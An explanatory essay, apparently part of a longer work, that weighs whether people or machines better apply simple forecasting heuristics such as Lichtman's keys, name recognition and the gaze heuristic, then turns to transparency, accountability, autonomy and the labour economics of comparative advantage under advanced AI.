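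When Lichtman forecast in 2024 that Kamala Harris would win, American University, where he teaches, reported that eight of his answers favoured her, three went against her, and two, about foreign policy, could still change. Even if both had gone against her, she would have had five against her, one short of the six that predict defeat. Trump won the presidency and the popular vote. Lichtman's forecasts since 1984 have now been right in nine of eleven elections, whether judged by the popular vote or by who won the presidency.

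Someone flipping coins would get at least nine of eleven right about 3 percent of the time, so Lichtman's record is better than luck would usually produce. It is less impressive than that figure suggests because landslides such as 1984 are easy to call, but Lichtman also predicted George H. W. Bush's win in 1988 when Bush was far behind in the polls. PollyVote, an election-forecasting project, prefers a test that doesn't depend on eleven yes-or-no results. Armstrong and Cuzán used the number of "true" answers in a regression to predict the share of the vote, with an average error of about two points. As in Einhorn's division of labour, Lichtman judges the inputs and a formula combines them.

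Reading the cues also lets the tally change with events while the rule stays the same. INFORMS (2020), a society for operations research, reports that early that year Trump looked likely to win, with four answers against him. The pandemic then turned both economic questions and the one about unrest against him, bringing the total to seven.

That flexibility didn't help in 2024. According to Fox 5 DC's *Allan Lichtman made the wrong presidential prediction in 2024* (2024), Lichtman said that the keys depend on "a rational, pragmatic electorate" and that this condition had broken down. He may be right, in which case the rule failed because the world had changed. But somebody who thought voters believed the economy was in recession and Trump was charismatic would have counted six answers against Harris and predicted the result correctly with the same rule. We can't tell from one election whether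 the rule or Lichtman's answers were at fault. To find out how much Lichtman himself contributes, several people and a language model would have to answer the 13 questions independently before each election, and a computer would count everyone's answers. With one election every four years, this would take a long time.

### Ignorance as an input

The recognition heuristic seems to need a person more than any other rule, because its input is that somebody has heard of one option and not the other. For *Predicting Wimbledon 2005 tennis results by mere player name recognition* (2007), Scheibehenne and Bröder asked 79 amateur tennis players and 105 laypeople in Berlin which of the 128 men in the tournament they had heard of. The average amateur recognised 39 percent of the names and the average layperson 9 percent.

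They then ranked the players by how many participants recognised them and predicted that the better-known player would win each match. This got 89 of the 127 matches right, or 70 percent. The two official world rankings got 69 and 70 percent, and betting odds got 79 percent. Part of the odds' lead may come from bookmakers updating them during the tournament, but the odds were also ahead in the first round (at least 78 percent against 71), when there were no earlier matches to learn from.

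Not recognising a player's name is informative because newspapers write more about successful players, and people learn names from newspapers. The rule depends on both links. Players can also be famous for other reasons, and fame lasts longer than form. Many people still recognise Björn Borg, for example, decades after his best years. The rule can therefore fail when conditions change. In one study, the shares of well-known companies did well in a rising market, but in a later study of a falling market, recognition failed completely as a guide.

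The participants also predicted matches themselves, so the study has figures for people as well as for the rule.

| First-round matches | Correct |
|---|---|
| Laypeople's own predictions | 52% |
| Amateurs' own predictions | 61% |
| Pooled recognition of all participants | 71% |
| Betting odds | 78–80% |

The people who supplied the data did clearly worse than the calculation that used it, mostly because they didn't know enough names. In the first round, the average layperson had heard of neither player in 52 of the 64 matches and could only guess. If she had followed the heuristic whenever it applied, she would have been right 69 percent of the time in those matches, but only about 54 percent of the time overall. Pooling solves this problem because different people know different names, and the pooled ranking left only one of 127 matches to a guess.

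People also lost a little accuracy by overruling the heuristic. When they picked the player they hadn't heard of, laypeople were right 34 percent of the time and amateurs 28 percent, both worse than a coin flip.

A machine can use people's recognition as data, as the calculation in this study did. It could also do without people by counting names in print. Scheibehenne and Bröder counted how often a Berlin newspaper and a national one had mentioned each player in the previous 12 months. Predicting a win for the player with more mentions was right 67 percent of the time, excluding matches where the two players had equal counts. That is three points below the score for pooled recognition. The gap is a low estimate of what the 184 people added here, because counting ties as guesses would lower the newspapers' score.

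The source of the count matters. Daily Research News Online's *Hitwise Reveals Tennis Winners* (2005) reported the most searched-for tennis players online that June. Anna Kournikova, who had recently stopped playing, was in the top ten, while Roger Federer, the top seed in the men's tournament and its eventual winner, was 27th. A program that ranked players by searches would have put Kournikova above Federer because it measured celebrity rather than skill. A person, or a test on past tournaments, has to determine which kind of fame to count.

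A machine could even do the recognising itself. Schooler and Hertwig (2005), in *How Forgetting Aids Heuristic Inference*, built a computer model of memory that learned names from how often they appeared in the environment and gradually forgot them. The recognition heuristic worked best when the model forgot at a moderate rate, because a memory that keeps everything recognises every option and the rule no longer applies. A large language model is close to that extreme, since its training data probably included all 128 names. It would have to use degrees of familiarity instead, or look up the rankings.

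### Catching a ball

The gaze heuristic gives people a different role, because here the input comes from their eyes while they move. Gigerenzer sets it out in three steps for someone trying to catch a ball that is high in the air: fix your gaze on the ball, start running, and adjust your speed so that the angle of your gaze stays constant. Let *h* be the height of the ball above eye level, α the angle of gaze above the horizontal, and *d* the player's distance from the spot directly under the ball. Then

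*d* = *h* / tan α

If α stays the same, *d* shrinks in proportion to *h* and reaches zero when the ball comes down to the player's eyes, so she never has to work out where it will land. At 45 degrees, for example, *d* is 20 metres when the ball is 20 metres up and 5 metres when it is 5 metres up.

This doesn't work while the ball is still climbing, because keeping the angle constant would mean running away from it. Collins describes another version in Behavioral Scientist, in which the player runs so that the ball moves at constant velocity in her gaze. Suppose there is no air resistance, the ball has horizontal speed *v*, and the player is already standing where it will land. After *t* seconds, she sees it at an angle whose tangent is *gt*/2*v*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so the tangent rises at a steady rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will go over her head and she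 should run back. If it slows down, she should run forward.

Either way, the rule is simple only for someone who can do the first step. In *Gut Feelings* (2007), Gigerenzer stresses that such heuristics rely on evolved abilities, here the ability to keep one's eyes on a moving object against a busy background. Most people do this without effort, but it was very hard for robots for a long time. A short description of a rule can leave out the abilities it relies on, so a programmer who copies the three steps into a computer has not copied the visual system that makes them easy.

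Some machines, though, have long been able to track a target without a person. Heat-seeking missiles have used a close relative of the rule since the 1950s. They steer to keep the direction to the target constant, and they need only a sensor that can follow a hot engine across a cold sky. Machine vision has since extended tracking to ordinary objects in ordinary scenes. In 2023, a drone called Swift, built at the University of Zurich, used an onboard camera and motion sensors to beat three champion pilots in races through a course of gates. The task was stable, because the course was fixed and the drone had practised it in simulation, but the result shows that fast tracking in flight no longer requires a human eye.

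Cheap computing has also weakened the reason for taking the shortcut. A robot with good cameras can estimate the ball's path, a calculation the gaze heuristic spares people, and drive to where the ball will land. The heuristic may still be better in gusty wind, because it keeps correcting itself, but a robot can run it too. Gigerenzer's point is then reduced to the practical question of whether the available sensors can supply the inputs the rule needs for each task.

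### Rules that machines invent

Even critics of expert judgment once left the choice of cues to experts. Dawes and Corrigan said in 1974 that the whole trick was to know which variables to look at and then how to add. Language models can now make some of those choices. In *LLM-Select* (2024), Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar gave such models only the names of the possible cues and a description of what to predict. The cues the models chose predicted about as well as cues that standard statistical methods selected from data.

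Machines have also invented whole rules. The research on automatic discovery that reproduced take-the-best also found strategies that psychologists hadn't described. One combines take-the-best with choosing the first option that is good enough.

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, taught such rules to people. Their participants planned routes through a network in which each stop hid a gain or a loss. Before setting off, they could pay to see what a stop hid. A learning algorithm worked out a good strategy for deciding where to look, and a second program, AI-Interpret, turned the strategy into a short flowchart. In a network where the largest gains and losses lay at the ends of the routes, a good rule was to look at the end points first and stop searching after finding the best possible value. Participants who had the flowcharts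 planned better in three kinds of problem, and the flowcharts helped more than practice with feedback on their performance.

People found the flowcharts tedious to follow, so Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues developed a program that writes the strategy as step-by-step instructions in plain language (*Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, 2022). The instructions improved people's decisions in planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage.

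In these experiments a machine invented the rule and people carried it out, the reverse of the usual roles. But the researchers had specified each problem completely, including the possible payoffs and their probabilities. In Gigerenzer's terms, this is risk, not uncertainty. The experiments show that a machine can invent a useful rule when someone has given it a complete description of the problem.

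Knauer and colleagues' work is closer to the situation Gigerenzer cares about, where there are few past cases to learn from. In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024), they asked language models to write decision trees from general knowledge about the problem, without any training data. These trees predicted better than trees fitted to the data on some small data sets, but fitted trees did at least as well on the others. Like other rules without fitted numbers, such a tree does well if the knowledge behind it is roughly right.

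Later work combines such knowledge with data. *Talking Trees* (2025) gives a language model that reasons step by step tools to build, check and change a tree on a small data set. The model's trees outperformed those from CART, the standard tree-fitting method that Breiman and his colleagues developed, but not the best complex models. In *LLM Meeting Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025), a language model reads the rules in a set of fitted trees and writes an improved one. These tests use existing data sets in which training and test cases come from the same source. Nobody seems to have asked a language model to write a rule just after a sudden change, left the rule unchanged, and compared it with rules that experts wrote on the same day. That comparison would test the claim that people invent better rules after such changes.

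### Does a rule's origin favour people?

Defenders of human judgment can reply that the machines depend on human knowledge. Language models learned from human writing, and the recency heuristic came from the psychology of memory. Katsikopoulos and colleagues recommend using psychological principles that "have evolved over millennia" as a benchmark for big-data models. If the winning rules are human rules, perhaps people should get the credit.

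People should get some of the credit for inventing a rule, but that doesn't mean they apply it best. People invented long division, and a pocket calculator does it better than they do. Goldberg's equations are an even closer case. Each was fitted to one psychologist's judgments, yet most of the psychologists predicted worse than their own models. Collins also separates the two roles, crediting people with knowing which cues to use but leaving the execution to the model.

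If someone chooses a good mortgage by following instructions that a program invented, the argument from origin, applied evenly, would also count her success as a victory for machines. Few people who credit human intelligence with the recency heuristic's wins would accept that. It seems more sensible to judge inventing a rule and applying it separately in both cases.

Evolution offers a better argument. A habit that has survived for a very long time has in effect passed many tests, in environments that changed in ways nobody planned for. That is a reason to try the recency heuristic before a formula with 45 variables, even without data. But it supports the rule, whether a person or a computer runs it. It supports the person over the machine only where she also has evolved equipment that the machine lacks, such as the eyesight she uses for the gaze heuristic. Long survival is also weak evidence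 of how well a habit suits flu statistics or bank failures, which our ancestors never had to forecast.

All of these jobs start from a question somebody has already chosen. Google's engineers chose to estimate the share of doctor visits related to flu, but they could have tried to forecast hospital admissions instead. Lichtman's record differs depending on whether the question is who wins the most votes or who becomes president. Accuracy can't show whether people or machines are better at choosing the question, because errors can be measured only once the question is fixed. A language model can suggest questions, and some may be good, but choosing among them depends on what someone wants the answer for.

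## Are there reasons to keep a person other than accuracy?

Even if a machine running a simple rule is at least as accurate as any person, a court, a hospital or a patient might want a person to decide, for reasons that a forecasting contest can't test. Gigerenzer and his co-authors give some of these reasons themselves.

### Decisions that people can check

Katsikopoulos and colleagues call a model transparent to a group of users if they can understand, memorise, teach and apply it, so the same model can be transparent to epidemiologists and opaque to everyone else. They consider transparency a right in a democracy, particularly in health and justice, where a model's output affects people who had no part in choosing it. They also expect it to have practical benefits, because practitioners tend to adjust opaque forecasts and may count the same factor twice. For example, a manager might raise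 a sales forecast for an upcoming holiday that the model has already allowed for.

A transparent rule, such as Jung and colleagues' two-cue bail rule, can let the person affected find a mistake in her own case. Suppose a 23-year-old has to post bail because a clerk mistakenly recorded one missed court date. Without the error she has 6 points instead of 12, and the rule would release her. She can work this out herself with a copy of her record and the table of points.

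In *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges that included fleeing a traffic officer. The court consulted COMPAS, the commercial program in Dressel and Farid's study, and it rated him a high risk. He got six years in prison and five years of supervision. Because the company kept the program's workings secret, he couldn't inspect or challenge them. The state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without the score. Katsikopoulos and Canellas reply that, if so, the score can't have added much.

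A judge sentenced Loomis, so having a person decide did not protect him from an opaque score. A computer applying the bail rule would have been easier to challenge. Transparency is a good reason to prefer simple rules to opaque models, but it isn't a reason to have a person rather than a computer apply them.

Choosing a simple rule that people can understand over a more complex model may lose little accuracy. Katsikopoulos and Canellas report a comparison on 64 classification tasks in which fast-and-frugal trees and tallying each got 20.9 percent of cases wrong on average, against 20.4 percent for CART. But CART's trees are also meant to be readable, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy people would lose by rejecting an opaque model.

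Unaided judgment does poorly on the same definition of transparency, because nobody can memorise or teach another person's intuition. A person can at least be asked for reasons, but the answer may be misleading. Mandeep Dhami observed several hundred bail hearings in two London courts, where magistrates are legally expected to consider many factors. Models that weighted 25 features correctly predicted 79 percent of new decisions, while trees with three questions predicted 89 percent. One such tree predicts a decision against bail unless the prosecution has granted it and neither the police nor an earlier court has imposed conditions. The magistrates said they were following due process. If the tree is close to how they decided, a defendant who asked for their reasons would have heard a misleading answer.

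Transparent rules help people who want to make the decision themselves. In a study by Brent Snook and colleagues, 215 prospective students and their guardians guessed where serial murderers lived from the locations of three of their crimes. Some learned the circle heuristic, which assumes that the murderer's home lies within a circle whose diameter joins the two crimes furthest apart. Those who learned it did about as well as a specialised computer program and better than people without a rule. However, a computer could also apply the circle heuristic.

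### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision harms someone, people want somebody to explain it, compensate the victim or lose their job over it. A program can't do this in any meaningful way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to remain valuable as "verifiers of last resort", because unchecked work by AI agents can create legal liability. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do all the work people do.)

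This is a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person doesn't have to decide every case. The head of a hospital can answer for its use of Green and Mehr's tree without seeing each patient. She would have to understand the tree, monitor its results and have the power to change it. Someone also has to hear appeals, such as the 23-year-old's complaint about her record, and a person could do this even if a computer calculates the original score.

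Responsibility can also distort decisions. Everyone can see the mistake when magistrates release a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a defendant they jailed would have behaved well. Katsikopoulos and Canellas suspect that the London magistrates followed the police and prosecutors to protect themselves, which Gigerenzer calls defensive decision making. Making a person accountable helps only if she must answer for both kinds of mistake.

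### Staying in charge of one's own life

Gigerenzer's best argument for keeping people in control is about freedom. In his interview with Behavioral Scientist, he objects to a future that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once described, in which people ask a search engine which job to take and follow its recommendation. Gigerenzer calls this technological paternalism. He wants people to have informed choice, which requires understanding their options as well as having several of them. He proposes "boosting", which means teaching people the skills to choose well instead of steering them towards a choice that somebody else prefers.

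Someone who marries whoever a program picks has given up something important even if the marriage is happy, because choosing a partner is part of leading her own life. The program's owner may also have different goals from hers. Gigerenzer points out that video sites recommend whatever keeps people watching, because they earn money from advertising. The more accurately a site predicts what will keep people watching, the more it threatens their control over their time.

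Gigerenzer weakens the argument by mixing it with claims about accuracy. He dismisses Schmidt's vision partly because algorithms can't deliver the precision their promoters promise. That objection would disappear once the algorithms improved. He doesn't need it, since he also says the paternalists win whenever people simply follow recommendations, however good or bad the algorithms are.

Gerd Gigerenzer warns that careless use of AI can make people lose skills and rely on it in unhealthy ways, according to the blurb for a podcast interview, BCG Henderson Institute's *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World with Gerd Gigerenzer*. This is partly an argument about future accuracy, because a doctor who always follows a program may make worse decisions when it fails than one who has kept practising.

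Self-direction matters mostly for choices about one's own life. A patient has a strong claim to choose her own treatment, but a judge has little claim to decide on intuition whether someone else goes to jail. People also don't have to do the calculation themselves to be self-directed. Someone who understands the recency heuristic and chooses to have a spreadsheet run it is still in charge, and is a very good example of boosting.

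### Deciding what outcomes are worth

The word "judgment" causes some confusion here because economists use it for a different skill. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, such as the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. It defines judgment as working out the payoff of each action in each possible situation. A bank, for example, has to decide how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to approve a fraudulent payment.

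Let *a* be the cost of refusing an honest payment, *b* the cost of approving a fraudulent one, and *p* the probability of fraud. If correct decisions cost nothing, refusing is better when *pb* is larger than (1 − *p*)*a*, which means when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is $5 and *b* is $95, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 5 percent chance of fraud. A bank that worries more about annoying its customers might set *a* at $20, which raises the threshold to about 17 percent. The first bank should refuse a payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud and the second should approve it, even though they agree on the forecast.

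In the contests between people and rules, "human judgment" meant a person's forecast, for example of whether a defendant would come to court. Judgment in the economists' sense would mean deciding how many missed court dates to accept to keep one more person out of jail. The bail rule's cut-off of 10.5 points reflects such a decision, as do the exits in Green and Mehr's tree. Scoring predictions by the percentage correct also involves this kind of judgment, because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Someone whose forecasts are always less accurate than a rule's may still know best what she wants, and skill at forecasting doesn't entitle anyone to decide what outcomes are worth to other people.

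How often a person is needed for this depends on the task. A bank can choose *a* and *b* once and have a machine apply them to millions of payments. Agrawal and colleagues also discuss a scan that shows a liver mass with a one-in-three chance of being malignant. One patient may dread the biopsy and another the uncertainty, so a doctor may have to ask each of them.

Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume machines can't do this. An earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), calls judgment uniquely human "at the moment" and considers what might happen when AI learns to predict it. A language model given a patient's past choices might predict quite well what she would prefer, but she is normally the one who can say whether the prediction is right.

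The 2018 paper also shows that better predictions make human judgment more valuable for noticing hidden costs but less valuable for noticing hidden benefits. Suppose a safe option pays 5, and a risky one pays 8 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones, which are equally likely. Without a forecast, a manager chooses the safe option, because the risky one pays only 4 on average. Noticing a hidden benefit of 4 in good conditions would change her mind, since the risky option would then pay 6 on average. Noticing a hidden cost of 4 would change nothing. Now suppose a machine predicts good conditions. She would choose the risky option whether or not she noticed the benefit, but noticing the cost would make her choose the safe option, because the risky one would pay only 4.

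In the same model, people judge less well when they have to oversee more decisions. The best policy is then to leave some decisions entirely to the machine, even though a person's input would have improved them. Whether to keep a person on a task therefore depends on what else she could do with her time, as well as on whether she is better at it.

### What comparative advantage means

Economists have studied that question since David Ricardo's work on trade in the early nineteenth century. Suppose a machine and a person can both make forecasts and conduct interviews equally well.

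| | Forecasts per hour | Interviews per hour | Forecasts given up per interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

The person is worse at both tasks, so she has no absolute advantage, but she has a comparative advantage in interviews because she gives up only half a forecast to do one, while the machine gives up two. Suppose that each of them works for an hour and they need 20 interviews. If the machine does the interviews, they take 0.4 hours, which leaves it time for 60 forecasts, and the person adds 10, for a total of 70. If the person does the interviews, the machine can make 100 forecasts.

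An accuracy study can't reveal this pattern because it measures the errors people and machines make on one task, while comparative advantage depends on how much each could produce in at least two. An exceptionally gifted person might complete 120 forecasts or 120 interviews an hour. She would beat the machine at forecasting, but she should still do interviews, because each interview takes the place of one forecast instead of two.

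Forbes isn't alone in using "comparative advantage" when the evidence is about something else. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) rates people's "comparative advantage" by whether a person does a task more effectively, whether the law requires a person, or whether the task loses its value if AI does it. The first of these is absolute advantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* includes situations with unknowable probabilities, the kind Gigerenzer emphasises, among the last areas of human comparative advantage, but calls the advantage there "strictly provisional".

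### Would it keep people in work?

The extra 30 forecasts exist only because machine time is scarce. An hour of the person's interviewing saves 0.4 hours of machine time. If a machine hour costs $50, that saves $20, and no employer who could use the machine would pay her more than that per hour. At $5 per machine hour, the most an employer would pay is $2. If another copy of the machine costs nothing to run, her work is worth nothing to the employer, even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed. If she wouldn't work for less than $10 an hour, she has a job only while a machine hour costs at least $25.

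Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models a whole economy on this principle. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power ("compute"), and that compute keeps growing. People's work still has value because it saves compute, but their wages can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace them. Restrepo also argues that comparative advantage doesn't reserve whole occupations for people, because when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one ends up producing both goods.

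Suppose an agency needs five forecasts and one interview for each job applicant. One machine and one person can process 20 applicants an hour if the person does all the interviews. With ten machines, the agency can process about 149 applicants an hour, but the person can still interview only 20, so the machines interview the rest. With 100 machines, she interviews 20 out of 1,434. In both cases, her hour of work adds about 5.7 applicants to the total, the same as 0.4 of a machine would add. Those 5.7 applicants are 3.8 percent of the total with ten machines and 0.4 percent with 100. In Restrepo's economy, labour's share of income goes to zero in the same way.

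Wages needn't fall below today's level, though. Restrepo calculates that total wages would be higher than before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This doesn't mean that every worker gains, and it requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company.)

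Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, call the benefits to workers "much less assured". They point out that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work contributes.

Thompson and colleagues are more reassuring about jobs. They say that many tasks still cost far more with AI than with people, and cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. A cost that halves every year falls about a thousandfold in a decade, so the estimate can be right only for tasks that are extremely expensive to automate today. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests that physical work could be among them, because moving around and handling objects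 may take enormous amounts of computation. If the machine in the example could do only one interview an hour, an hour of interviews by a person would save 20 machine hours instead of 0.4.

A limited number of chips may not be enough to keep machine time expensive. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), owners of compute can keep charging a scarcity premium only while demand is high enough to use all the chips' capacity. If some machines are idle, an extra hour of machine time costs little more than the electricity, and the most an employer would pay a person falls too.

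*Organizing Intelligence*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), gives the most detailed recent model. Its example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The coordinators are weak at both tasks but help others work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores on the two tasks, which is 1.8 for a coder or writer alone and 5 for a team with equal numbers of each. An AI that matches the average person working alone therefore doesn't put any of these people out of work. But it lowers the pay of coders and writers from 4.15 to 2.90, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1.

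When the AI becomes better than everyone at both tasks, coders and writers earn 0.39 and keep working because not working is worth only 0.25. At the threshold of superintelligence, where the AI also coordinates better than any person, the coders and writers still have jobs but the coordinators don't. Imas and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts and that they haven't modelled what happens if the AI improves further. The result also depends on people having poor alternatives. In another version, the value of not working is raised to 1 and the AI's coordination gradually improves, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at the same point.

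Such wages might not be enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. The post compares people to horses, whose numbers have fallen by about 40 percent worldwide since 1890, and by 90 percent in Europe. The comparison is imperfect, because people can own machines and vote on how to share what the machines produce. But that income wouldn't depend on how well people forecast, or on whether they work at all.
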